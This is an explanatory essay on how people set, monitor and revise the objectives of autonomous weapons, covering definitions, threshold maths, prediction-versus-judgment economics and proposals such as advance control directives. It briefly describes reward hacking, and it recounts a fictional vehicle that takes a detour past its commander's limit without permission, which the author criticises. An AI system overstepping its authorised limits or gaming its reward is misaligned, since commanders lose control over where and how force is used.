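# Human responsibility for setting, monitoring and revising the objectives of autonomous weapons

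## What it means to give a weapon an objective

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has switched it on, can select and attack targets without further human approval. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They have not agreed on binding rules. The treaty's review conference in November 2026 ended with a decision to continue the work for two more years, as A News reported in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

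A weapon's objective is whatever people build or tell it to achieve, including the limits it must stay within. People set this objective long before an attack, by deciding what the weapon should treat as a target, how certain the identification must be, and how to weigh a wrongful shot against a missed one. Much of the public argument is about a later decision, whether a person should have to approve the attack itself.

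### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The United States has had a written definition of an autonomous weapon system since 2012. The current version, in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers any weapon system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The earlier edition used "human operator"; Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the newer one drops the adjective but defines an operator as a person. The wording may change again because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year.

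This definition depends on the part a person plays in choosing the target, not on the hardware or the presence of a supervisor. A weapon that an officer watches and can stop is still autonomous if it can fire without a further order.

The definition excludes a remotely piloted drone as long as its operator picks the target and decides to fire. It also excludes what the directive calls semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile launched at a chosen ship is the standard example. A particular formation of six enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An order to destroy any tank of that model in a valley therefore requires an autonomous weapon.

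Some software only recommends targets. It may sort imagery, track vehicles and propose a strike, but a person decides whether to fire. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) matches the popular phrase human "in the loop" to the official category of semi-autonomous weapons, and human "on the loop" to supervised autonomous weapons. US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) stressed in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

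These distinctions are less clear in practice. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to an investigation described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, people directed the drone towards the station and its software then selected the object to hit, probably some propane tanks. Software that recommends targets can also become software that selects them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that a program which assigns targets to a fleet of drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can do so without an operator. That seems right if the test is whether a person or software selects the target.

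The states in the Geneva talks reached a broadly similar definition in September 2026, in a text that Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes as non-binding. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), clarifies that a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. An autonomous weapon in this sense can therefore have an objective that comes from people. The final text affirms the need for human control and judgment, but it no longer refers to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). People settle a good part of what a weapon will do during those stages.

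The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a description of targets and a set of limits, though others have already made many of these choices for the user. Because the surroundings trigger the weapon, the user does not choose the exact target or the exact time and place of the strike. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treats this as the core problem.

### An imaginary ship

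A hypothetical ship defending itself against missiles illustrates an ordinary sequence of choices. A missile that flies just above the waves may leave the crew less than a minute to respond, so the captain switches the defence to automatic when an attack looks likely, and an officer watches, ready to stop it. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised systems of this kind from the extra senior review that it requires for most other autonomous weapons.

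Giving a weapon an objective begins with a requirement. For example, a naval staff might write that the system must stop nine in ten missiles in raids of up to eight, and set a limit on shots at civilian aircraft. Leaving out that limit would also be a decision by the staff.

A contractor then collects radar and camera recordings, and annotators label each one as a missile, a warplane, an airliner, a drone or a bird. A program called a classifier learns from these labelled recordings to estimate the probability that whatever the sensors pick up (a "track", in naval language) belongs to each category. It can only choose among the listed categories, so if nobody thought to include medical helicopters, it will classify a medical helicopter as something else.

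A different program picks which interceptor to fire at which track, and when. It learns in simulated raids from a score the engineers devise. For example, they might deduct 1 point for every missile that gets through and 10 for every shot at a civilian aircraft.

Next comes the engagement threshold, the probability above which the system may fire. The threshold looks like a technical setting, but it contains a view about the relative badness of two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a missile, and let a wrongful shot be *W* times as bad as a missile let through. Ignore the price of interceptors and assume that they always hit. Firing then carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*W*, and holding fire an expected loss of *p*. Firing is the better choice when

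*p* > *W* / (*W* + 1).

With the engineers' *W* of 10, that means firing above roughly 0.91. Suppose the captain, expecting a raid, sets the threshold at 0.7, which makes sense only for someone who thinks a wrongful shot is about 2.3 times as bad as a missed missile. The ship then has two moral judgments about how much worse a wrongful shot is, one made by a training team some years ago and the other by its captain. If a track comes in at 0.8, the captain's setting permits a shot, but the trained program, if it learned its score well, will hold fire because of a stricter threshold that quite possibly nobody on board knows about.

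The remaining choices are made closer to the attack. The captain limits the mission to a sector of sea and sky, a number of hours and certain types of target (missiles, say, but not piloted aircraft). Boulanin and colleagues list limits like these among the main means of human control. Rules of engagement, which are higher command's orders on when its units may use force, might allow automatic mode only after a specific warning. These orders bind the captain, but they don't affect the software until somebody turns them into settings.

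Afterwards a team reviews the recordings and decides what happened and whether it was a success. If an interceptor brought down a stray reconnaissance drone, the team can log that as a kill or a waste, and its choice will affect the next round of labels and scores.

| Stage | Who acts | What is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Naval staff, procurement officials | The task, the performance demanded, the errors they will tolerate |
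| Labelled data | Contractor, annotators | The categories, and which examples belong to each |
| Training reward | Engineers | The points for each outcome, and so the rates of exchange between them |
| Engagement threshold | Programme office (permitted range), captain (setting) | How certain an identification must be before the system fires |
| Mission limits | Captain, task-force commander | Area, time and types of target |
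| Rules of engagement | Government, higher command | The circumstances in which the crew may use force at all |
| Assessment afterwards | Captain, analysts, investigators | What counts as success, and what to change |

Real navies also divide the work, though differently. The people in the second column may never meet, and the work in the top and bottom rows can be done years apart.

### Where the goal sits in the software

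The imaginary ship contains three kinds of software, and the word "goal" means something different in each.

The mission limits are hand-written rules, such as one that forbids firing if the track is outside a given sector. A programmer could write the whole defence this way, with a rule to fire on anything that approaches above a certain speed and sends no friendly identification signal. The program contains only the conditions for firing, while the purpose of each rule is known to its writers and recorded in their documents. Anyone who reads code can inspect the conditions, and a programmer can change one by editing a line. But a rule covers only the situations its writer thought of.

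The classifier is trained on labelled recordings instead of being given rules of this sort. During training it guesses a label for each recording, and an algorithm compares the guess with the annotator's label and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the error. The classifier's goal, if it has one, is to agree with the annotators, and that goal includes nothing about ships or their defence. The military purpose comes in through the list of categories, any extra penalty that engineers attach to particular errors, and the threshold.

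The program that assigns interceptors is trained by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions and is scored on the results. At each moment the program receives a *state*, here the position, speed and classifier probabilities of every track and the number of interceptors left. It produces an *action*, such as firing at the nearest track or waiting. The simulator returns a *reward*, a number calculated with the engineers' formula, the reward function. The *policy* is the mapping from states to actions, typically a neural network. Training starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The simulator runs a raid and totals the rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to high totals become more probable. Over many thousands of raids, the totals rise. Unlike a classifier, which learns from correct labels supplied by annotators, the program is never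 shown the correct action and learns only from its rewards.

The total that training pushes up usually has the form

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

where each *r* is the reward at one step and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Engineers pick *γ* too. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now, and a policy trained on that basis may spend its interceptors on the first wave of missiles and have few left for the next. This is a tactical preference, and it can enter the weapon without any tactician having looked at it.

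In reinforcement learning, the goal is explicit in the reward function, but this function is normally not installed on the ship. The ship carries the trained policy, a large set of numbers with no separate entry for "protect the ship" or for the penalty of 10. A captain who wants a higher penalty cannot set one, because the engineers would have to change the reward function and train the policy again. A high score also does not guarantee that the policy does what the engineers intended, since it may have found a way to collect points without achieving their purpose, a fault known as reward hacking.

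### Three rules of law

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all other weapons. Three of its rules matter most for objectives.

*Distinction* requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objects, not at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule compares expectations before the attack, so a bad result does not by itself prove a breach. *Precautions* require those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians by verifying the target, choosing weapons and timing with civilians in mind, and calling off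 the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

On the imaginary ship, distinction concerns the airliner that resembles a threat on radar. Proportionality concerns the ferry underneath, where the debris will fall. Precautions might mean closing the sector that faces a busy port before anyone switches to automatic. The classifier's probability helps with distinction but doesn't account for the ferry. A News makes the general point that deciding whether to attack involves more than identifying a target.

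### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose the system shoots down an airliner, and investigators find that the annotators had followed a vague instruction and labelled some slowly climbing airliners as drones. The question of who is responsible has at least four meanings.

Being responsible for a harm can mean having caused it. In this sense, the software, the annotators and the captain who switched it on were all responsible. A storm or a faulty valve can be responsible in the same way.

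Asking who is responsible can mean asking whose job carried a duty. The captain answers for the ship, for example, and a programme manager answers for the testing. They have these duties before anything goes wrong, and keep them even when someone else makes the mistake.

Responsibility can mean moral blame, which depends on what each person knew, or should have known, and could have done about it. The annotators may deserve very little blame, while a manager who read the vague instruction and let it through deserves much more.

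Responsibility can also mean legal liability, which concerns whom a court can punish or order to pay. Criminal liability generally requires intent or another culpable state of mind, but a state may owe compensation even if no individual committed a crime.

People who disagree about autonomous weapons often mean different things by "responsibility". In 2019 the states in the Geneva talks affirmed, in a principle quoted by Boulanin and colleagues, that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". That principle keeps duties and liabilities with people, but it does not establish which person, if any, deserves the blame for the airliner.

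On the imaginary ship, every row of the table depends on a person, though nobody chose to shoot down an airliner. One question is whether real objectives still depend on people to this extent, which becomes harder to answer as software takes over more of the labelling, scoring and tuning. Another is who is responsible, and in which of the four senses, for an objective that proves wrong.

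## The view that machines predict and people decide what matters

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the security scholar Jon Lindsay argue that better software will make armies depend more on people. They reason from a familiar pattern in economics: when bread gets cheaper, people buy more of the butter they eat with it. Machine learning has made prediction easier, but an army can't use a prediction until someone has decided what the army wants. People who can decide that well should therefore become more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay made this case in a short essay titled *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), and then in an *International Security* article titled *Prediction and Judgment* (2022).

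### Four parts of a decision

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here means using available information to fill in missing information, whether or not it concerns the future. The imaginary ship's classifier makes a prediction when it estimates that a radar track is a missile.

Judgment also has a narrow meaning, which is deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. Economists call this setting the payoffs. In the example from The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, software can estimate the chance of rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the bother of an umbrella. On the ship, the penalty of 10 points for a shot at a civilian aircraft was a judgment of this kind.

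A commander's central judgment is defining the utility function, a rule that ranks outcomes by giving each one a value. Goldfarb and Lindsay use the term for the positive objectives that force should achieve and the negative limits on it, such as rules of engagement. They think AI offers little help with these because the choices depend on political preferences and moral values. It can help more with planning and running an operation, which mixes judgment with prediction.

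The human share of the work may not shrink as machines take over more of it. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that industrial armies mechanised action and later ones automated much of the collection of data, and that each time the human work moved to another part of the decision and headquarters grew. They expect easier prediction to have the same effect, because somebody must decide what should depend on each new prediction. Some of those people will be junior. A corporal with an AI system will have to ask whether the data behind a prediction are reliable and whether acting on it serves the mission, and may also have to reprogram the system.

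On this view, if software becomes good at solving a problem, an intelligent opponent will change the problem, for instance by adopting new tactics, corrupting the data or presenting targets that are morally harder to attack. An objective that made sense in the first month of a war may then need revision in the second. The economist Andrea Prat described the same difficulty in banking in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019). A bank trains its fraud detector on past fraud, but fraudsters respond to the detector, and no data exist yet on what they will do next. Prat concluded that this makes judgment harder, because the bank must also work out how other people will react to its software.

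Lindsay later found a military precedent in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) retells the objections of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from one of the programme's advisory panels. Parnas argued that nobody can write fire-control software without assuming something about the enemy's weapons, and that the enemy can change those weapons on the day of battle. People normally make military software reliable by repairing it in use, and the navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter to do this. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Parnas's argument supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's view that people need to revise objectives, but in the war he describes, people would not have time to revise them.

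### Where they expect automation to work

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data is available and how difficult the judgment is, and they do not think that people should make every military decision.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation risk (targeting error) |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming (intelligence and planning) | Human advantage (strategy and command) |

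Judgment is "defined" when people can state beforehand what they want in each situation. If they also have plenty of good data, a machine can take over the task. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay now works, cites Goldfarb and Lindsay's example of the mining company Rio Tinto. Its driverless trucks follow well-mapped routes and need little attention unless something blocks the road. Where data are plentiful but the aims are hard to settle, as in intelligence work, software can sort the material while people guide it, check it and notice when a change of mission has made the data irrelevant. Goldfarb and Lindsay give people the advantage in strategy and command, where the data are poor and the aims are difficult.

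The "automation risk" box, where the machine has a clear goal but bad information, matters most for weapons. A weapon may fire on civilians or friendly troops because it misidentifies them as the target, even though it is pursuing the objective it was given. The clear goal adds to the danger because it removes the usual reason for consulting a person.

Whether targeting belongs in the upper row is debatable. "Destroy tanks of this model" is a defined aim, and hitting a tractor by mistake is a failure of prediction. But the law of proportionality also requires someone to weigh destroying the tank against harm to people nearby, and that judgment is hard to define in advance. A single attack can therefore fall in both rows. Goldfarb and Lindsay allow that many military tasks are mixed, and they expect poor data and difficult judgments to occur together more often in war than in commerce. They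 base this on argument and historical analogy, not on measurements from units that use AI. Lindsay has kept to this view, advising people to look at logistics, repairs and personnel systems before killer robots. Georgia Tech's *Jon Lindsay on NPR's Short Wave Podcast* (2026) quotes Lindsay as saying, "Decision support systems are where the real action is."

### The model behind the argument

Goldfarb had earlier worked out the economics with two colleagues at Toronto in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019). Textbook decision theory assumes that a decision-maker is unsure about the state of the world but knows what each action would be worth in each state. Their model differs in that the decision-maker must also find out what each action would be worth.

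The decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which always yields *S*, and a risky action, which yields either *R*, which is more than *S*, or *r*, which is less. The world is in one of two states. At the start, the decision-maker doesn't know which, and knows only that the risky action has probability *v* of yielding *R* in any given state. The decision-maker learns the actual state through prediction and uses judgment to work out what the risky action would yield if a particular state occurred.

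Suppose a truck near a village is carrying either ammunition or fuel. The safe action is to leave it alone and the risky action is to attack. A sensor might establish that the load is fuel, but someone has to work out whether burning a fuel truck beside these houses would be a success or a disaster, and to work out the same separately for an ammunition truck.

Let *R* = 10, *r* = −40 and *S* = 0. Suppose that the two loads are equally likely, that an attack is the good choice with probability 0.6 for each, and that exercising judgment does not itself reduce the payoff. The expected payoffs are then as follows.

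| | No judgment | Free judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **No prediction** | 0 | 3.6 |
| **Perfect prediction** | 0 | 6 |

Without prediction or judgment, attacking the truck is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−40) = −10 on average. Leaving it alone is worth 0, so the decision-maker does not attack.

Perfect prediction alone does not raise the payoff. The decision-maker learns that the truck carries fuel but still does not know whether attacking a fuel truck here is good or bad. An attack is still worth −10 on average, so the payoff stays at 0.

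With judgment alone, the decision-maker works out in advance whether an attack would be right for each load, but doesn't know which load is present. There is a 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 chance that an attack is right for both loads, in which case the decision-maker attacks and gains 10. There is a 0.48 chance that it is right for only one. An attack would then be equally likely to yield 10 or −40, an average of −15, so the decision-maker holds back. In the remaining 0.16 of cases, an attack is wrong for both loads, and the decision-maker also holds back. The expected payoff is 0.36 × 10 = 3.6.

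With both prediction and judgment, the decision-maker knows the load and what an attack on it would be worth. Attacking is then the right choice 60% of the time, and the expected payoff is 6. Prediction adds 2.4 of that, whereas the same sensor added nothing when nobody had exercised judgment. The whole gain comes from cases where the right choice depends on the load.

Judgment usually takes time, so Agrawal and colleagues let payoffs lose value while the decision-maker thinks. Let *q* be the share of value that survives the time spent thinking about one load. With prediction, the decision-maker has only one load to think about, and the payoff is 6*q*. Without it, the decision-maker must clear both loads before attacking, and the payoff is 3.6*q*². Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.6 with prediction and about 0.4 without, so prediction makes better judgment more valuable. Raising it from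 0.9 to 1 adds 0.6 with prediction and about 0.68 without, so prediction makes better judgment slightly less valuable. Agrawal and colleagues prove a similar result, in which prediction and judgment are complements until judgment becomes quick and easy, and substitutes after that. Prediction therefore tends to raise the value of judgment, but not always. War probably fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, because judgment there is slow and hard.

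*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2018) finds that better prediction makes it more valuable to notice hidden costs and less valuable to notice hidden opportunities. A hidden opportunity makes the risky action better than it looks, and a hidden cost makes it worse. When prediction is poor, the default is the safe action, and only a hidden opportunity can change it. When prediction is good, a favourable result makes the risky action the default, and only a hidden cost can change that. If this carries over to weapons, then as identification improves, the most useful person on the imaginary ship is the one who notices a hidden cost, such as the ferry.

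### From payoffs to an engagement threshold

The imaginary ship's threshold rule has a more general form, in which the single weight *W* becomes a ratio of two payoffs, *C*/*B*. Let a correct attack bring a benefit *B* and a wrong one do harm *C*, and count holding fire as 0. With *p* now the probability that the object is a legitimate target, the expected value of attacking is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

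This is above 0 when *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the rule is to attack only if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

In the truck example, *B* was 10 and *C* was 40, so the threshold was 0.8. A decision-maker with even odds on the load held back because a probability of 0.5 is below that threshold.

With *B* still at 10, the threshold is 90/100 = 0.90 if a wrongful attack does harm of 90, and 990/1000 = 0.99 if it does harm of 990. The sensor, the classifier and the target are the same in both cases, and the only difference is how bad someone judges a wrongful attack to be. Any threshold *t* implies that a wrongful attack is *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as a correct one is good, which is about 2.3 times at the captain's 0.7, 9 times at 0.90 and 99 times at 0.99. An officer who lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.90 therefore divides the relative weight of a wrongful attack by eleven, though the officer may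 describe this as a change of nine points. Press accounts of recent wars mention numbers like these, usually without the value judgment they contain.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the same rule from the costs of false positives and false negatives.

The formula works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the objects scored at 0.9 are targets. When data are sparse, *p* may be poorly calibrated. A classifier in unfamiliar surroundings may score farm machinery at 0.97, and a commander who set a high threshold of 0.95 to protect civilians will still attack it. A threshold therefore offers limited protection in the "automation risk" box. A single threshold also treats *C* as constant, though a wrongful shot over a busy port may do far more harm than one over open sea.

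Engineers can also build the value choice into the classifier by weighting some errors more heavily than others during training. Gans asks when this is better than training for accurate probabilities and applying the values afterwards through a threshold. With a perfect learner, the two methods give the same decisions. Real training, however, includes penalties on extreme answers, which tend to pull scores towards the middle. A clear case and a doubtful one may then get scores too close for a later threshold to separate reliably.

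*Misaligned by Design* (2025) treats the choice of training penalties as a problem of incentives for a machine that learns imperfectly. Gans reports related work showing that weighted penalties can weaken the incentive to learn and make a predictor less useful, even for the purpose behind the weights. Gans's own result is that if weighting reduces the gain from learning more, applying values after training is at least as good as weighting the penalties, for any objective the user may later adopt. Some common weightings do not meet this condition, so engineers would have to check whether theirs does.

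For weapons, this argument is about revision, because a captain can reset a threshold but not the training weights. But Gans also finds that building the values in beforehand can give better results when the person who receives a probability lacks the time or attention to turn it into a good decision. A crew with less than a minute to respond is close to that case, which would favour having the trade-off set in advance by people ashore, who will not be present when the weapon fires.

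### Whether only people can judge

Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model that machines cannot judge, but do not prove it. In a footnote to their 2019 chapter, they write that "only humans can do judgment". In their 2018 paper, they more cautiously call judgment uniquely human "at the moment" and describe how that might change. Each time a person overrules a machine because of a hidden drawback, the episode becomes data. After enough episodes, the machine can predict what the person would have done, and prediction replaces judgment.

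They name several obstacles, including that some events are too rare to supply enough examples and that workers may sabotage the training of their replacements. I think rarity makes strategy harder to automate than targeting, because a government decides on war a few times in a generation, whereas a long campaign can produce thousands of approved and rejected strikes. A machine trained on those decisions would learn the judgments of the people who made them, including the bad ones.

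By 2025 the same economists had moved some way from their starting assumption. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) divide judgment into opportunity judgment, the ability to see that something could be improved, and payoff judgment, the ability to know what to do in a given state. They find that better tools always raise the value of opportunity judgment, but raise the value of payoff judgment only if people do not cut their own effort too much in response. They also treat generative AI as supplying aspects of both. This concession matters for Goldfarb and Lindsay's view because they assign payoff judgment to commanders. Language models have also literally set payoffs, by writing reward functions for simulated robots.

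In 2022, Lindsay left open when people will automate judgment and whether some components of it can never be automated, Georgia Tech reported. According to an analysis published by CSIS, AI does make people more important in command, but the line between machine prediction and human judgment is likely to blur.

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic takes this point furthest in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), which considers agents built on large language models. These agents can plan a task, use other software and check their own progress. If a commander told such an agent to maintain air superiority over a sector, it might divide the order into sub-goals, such as watching the area, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions, and reorder them when a new radar track appears. It might also decide whether conflicting evidence matters, such as when a drone's camera shows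 four vehicles and a patrol reports a small convoy. Davidovic concludes that human judgment has little effect in the parts of an operation where such agents work, and that some uses of them in lethal operations cannot be justified for the foreseeable future.

Much of this concerns systems that armies may only be starting to build. Davidovic finds no public evidence, for example, that Anduril's battle-management system, Lattice, has a language model at its core. But the US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management, and its innovation unit has offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

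The commander still chose air superiority as the goal, as Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply, but an order of a few words leaves most payoffs unstated. It does not specify how many interceptors to use for the sector, or how much risk to an airliner to accept. If the agent fills in those values, people have set the overall goal but left many of the trade-offs to the agent.

### One judgment, many attacks

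Even if only people can set payoffs, they need not do it often. Goldfarb and Lindsay note that when people can specify a judgment in advance, they can automate the whole task and apply that judgment to many situations. This encourages an organisation to move decisions to the top: "The commander commands, and the machines faithfully execute." When situations are too varied for this, people further down the ranks make more of the judgments. Their view is thus compatible with a fully autonomous weapon whose values came from a handful of officials, so human judgment may become more important while very few people exercise it.

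A decision's difficulty does not guarantee that people will keep making it. Agrawal and colleagues speculate in their 2019 chapter that organisations will automate decisions in the most common situations, because they know what to do in them, and in the most obscure ones, because nobody knows anything better than a standard default. People would judge the cases in between. For a weapon the obvious default is to hold fire, though the crew of a ship under missile attack might choose the opposite. Choosing either default is a judgment about payoffs.

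In their 2025 paper, however, they argue that automation requires people to make their judgments beforehand, and that as tools improve, it may become more worthwhile to keep a person who can judge each case. They also argue that full automation is brittle when the stakes are high. But Goldfarb does not treat automation as bad in itself. According to the notes to an interview, *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, he agreed with criticism of the slogan "augmentation good, automation bad".

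The model includes no way to hold the person who sets the payoffs accountable for them. Its one decision-maker both chooses the action and receives the payoff. In a real attack, an engineer may set a payoff of −40 for a loss that a village suffers, and the villagers' losses count only if the engineer includes them. Goldfarb and Lindsay see the problem in the military, writing that "everyone is responsible, and no one is" as judgment spreads through an organisation.

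The model also does not show that people judge well, because its decision-maker never gets a payoff wrong. Suppose the person in the truck example knows the load but mistakes a good attack for a bad one, or the reverse, in a fraction *e* of cases. The expected payoff then falls from 6 to 6 − 22*e*. Someone who errs more than about 27% of the time would do better never to attack, however good the sensor is. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge in their 2018 paper that human judgment has biases and that using less of it might sometimes improve decisions.

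Organisations can also reward the wrong judgment. Prat gives the example of a university that uses AI to select applicants who will earn high grades. Grades are easy to predict and count, but the university's aim is to produce graduates who reflect well on it decades later, and nobody knows exactly how the two are related. Leaders judged only on grades have little reason to find out. A military staff judged on the number of targets destroyed would be in a similar position.

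Human attention is also limited. In the 2018 paper, a person has formal authority over many kinds of decision but judges each less well the more kinds they supervise. The person does best by concentrating on the kinds where judgment matters most and following the machine's prediction for the rest. Agrawal and colleagues call this ceding "real authority" to the machine, which happens even for decisions the person would have made better. When the consequential kinds become more common, the person leaves still more kinds of decision to the machine.

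## The view that objectives set in advance are enough for responsible delegation

A commander who cannot attend to every decision during a battle could make the important ones beforehand. Several philosophers and defence writers think this is enough for responsible command. People would deliberate without time pressure, set a goal and its limits, test the system, release it, and answer for the result. They would not have to approve each attack or, in some versions of the view, monitor the system after its release.

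In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) compares setting a weapon's objectives in advance to planting a garden. Gardeners feel responsible for the harvest six months after planting. Devitt infers that a commander could likewise be responsible for a weapon that acts faster than people can think, or so slowly that their attention wanders.

### Advance control directives

Devitt's proposal draws on advance care directives, which appeared in the 1970s so that patients could refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation near the end of life. Doctors act on a patient's earlier decision once the patient can no longer decide, and the choice is still the patient's even if the result is death. Devitt asks whether a commander could sign instructions for a weapon in the same way and remain responsible for what it does later.

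An "advance control directive" would govern an autonomous system during a specified period when it is out of communication and people cannot intervene. To prepare it before the mission, a team made up of the commander, lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists, decision scientists and operational staff would build a simulation from what they know about their own forces, the enemy, the weather and the terrain. They would then run scenarios at a speed people can follow, slowing down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds and speeding up an undersea patrol that lasts for weeks. From these runs they would choose which actions to permit, what should trigger each one, and the order in which they should happen. They would check that the system carries out the orders as they meant them, and adjust it if not.

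The commander in charge of the preparation then signs. Devitt expects this commander to know the system intimately. More senior officers would need a summary of the system's main decision points, and Devitt suggests they should generally accept ultimate responsibility for deploying it.

Devitt lists nine things that a directive might contain, and leaves the details to each state:

- a description of the system, including its weaknesses
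- the conditions in which it may operate
- the missions and parameters that the commander authorises
- the legal obligations
- the commander's goals, risk preferences and values
- the division of responsibility between manufacturer and commander
- safety procedures
- plans for recovering a damaged system
- the records it must keep for later review

On the imaginary ship, such a document could record both the captain's threshold of 0.7 and the engineers' penalty of 10, with a name beside each. Somebody would still have to notice that the two numbers are inconsistent, and Devitt's list does not require anyone to compare them.

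Devitt gives no rule for when a directive lapses, other than at the end of the specified period. The medical parallel suggests that it should lapse when contact returns, since patients who regain the ability to decide can make their own decisions again. In Devitt's scheme, the system then sends its records to the commander, and planners use them to prepare a directive for the next operation.

Devitt argues that if a state thinks a use of an autonomous weapon is justified, it should set out the justification in a document that others can examine. Devitt does not claim that such a directive makes any particular weapon acceptable. The less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. Devitt supports the proposal with analogy and argument, not with a trial. Australia, Devitt's case study, had not committed to the idea.

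### Command by intent

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, borrow Devitt's phrase but give the machine more freedom. They start from mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits on risk, and leaves the method to them. Devitt's directive specifies permitted actions, whereas Hepworth and colleagues want the machine to work from the commander's purpose. The machine could also divide a mission into parts and assign them to other machines.

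Proponents of this view offer setting objectives in advance as a replacement for meaningful human control, the disputed standard of human involvement needed to properly attribute a use of force to people. They take that standard to require direct oversight and a real chance to intervene. They argue that an enemy can jam the communications link that oversight depends on, and that waiting for a person gives up the speed that made the machine useful.

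In a fictional example, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an unmanned vehicle. The vehicle's software offers three routes. The commander picks a partly covered one, puts concealment ahead of speed, and asks for a report and a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track. The detour adds 7%, and the vehicle's request for guidance fails to get through, so it takes the detour without permission. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

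Hepworth and colleagues count this as the kind of good initiative a commander would expect from a soldier. But the software kept to the limit only until it calculated that the mission was more important. That seems harmless when it results in a slightly longer drive. A weapon that left its permitted area for the same reason would be attacking targets that nobody had authorised, and the commander's later approval could not undo the attack.

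Hepworth and colleagues also rely heavily on the story in their argument. It is part of their reason for revising an earlier assessment of whether machines can follow the principles of mission command. They change four verdicts, including those on commander's intent and disciplined initiative, from "yes and no" to "yes". The story illustrates their idea, but an invented mission that ends well doesn't show that a real machine would interpret an order correctly.

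### The decision to start

The American version of the view puts most weight on the moment when a person starts an attack. Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, set it out in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Work proposes seven principles, under which a human chain of command must set the objectives, methods and limits. Only people may decide to begin a sequence of actions that could kill, and they cannot transfer responsibility for that decision to a machine. Whoever authorises the weapon must know enough about its performance, the target and the surroundings, including any civilians, to judge whether the attack is lawful. After that, the weapon may finish the sequence on its own within its legal, geographical and time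 limits. Work thinks an attack meets the standard of human judgment if it follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack, so later supervision is optional. Commanders must still act on evidence that a weapon is not working as intended, and investigate any unintended attack on noncombatants.

Work's example against compulsory supervision is an air-dropped weapon that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each munition finds and attacks a vehicle within seconds. A rule requiring a person to approve every attack would mean 40 operators, one per munition. Work adds that such a rule could push commanders towards unguided weapons, which need no supervision but may do more damage to whatever is nearby.

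Work wants people to take responsibility for any uncertainty in the weapon's behaviour too. Under this standard, a commander cannot avoid responsibility by saying that nobody could have known what the weapon would do. But a commander can still meet the standard while releasing a weapon whose results are hard to predict, provided that the commander judged the attack lawful on sufficient information. Work does not say how much information is sufficient.

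### The argument from speed

The military case for deciding in advance depends largely on speed. If an enemy's software can find a target and fire within seconds, a force that waits for a person's approval may fire too late, so the person would have to give it before the fight begins.

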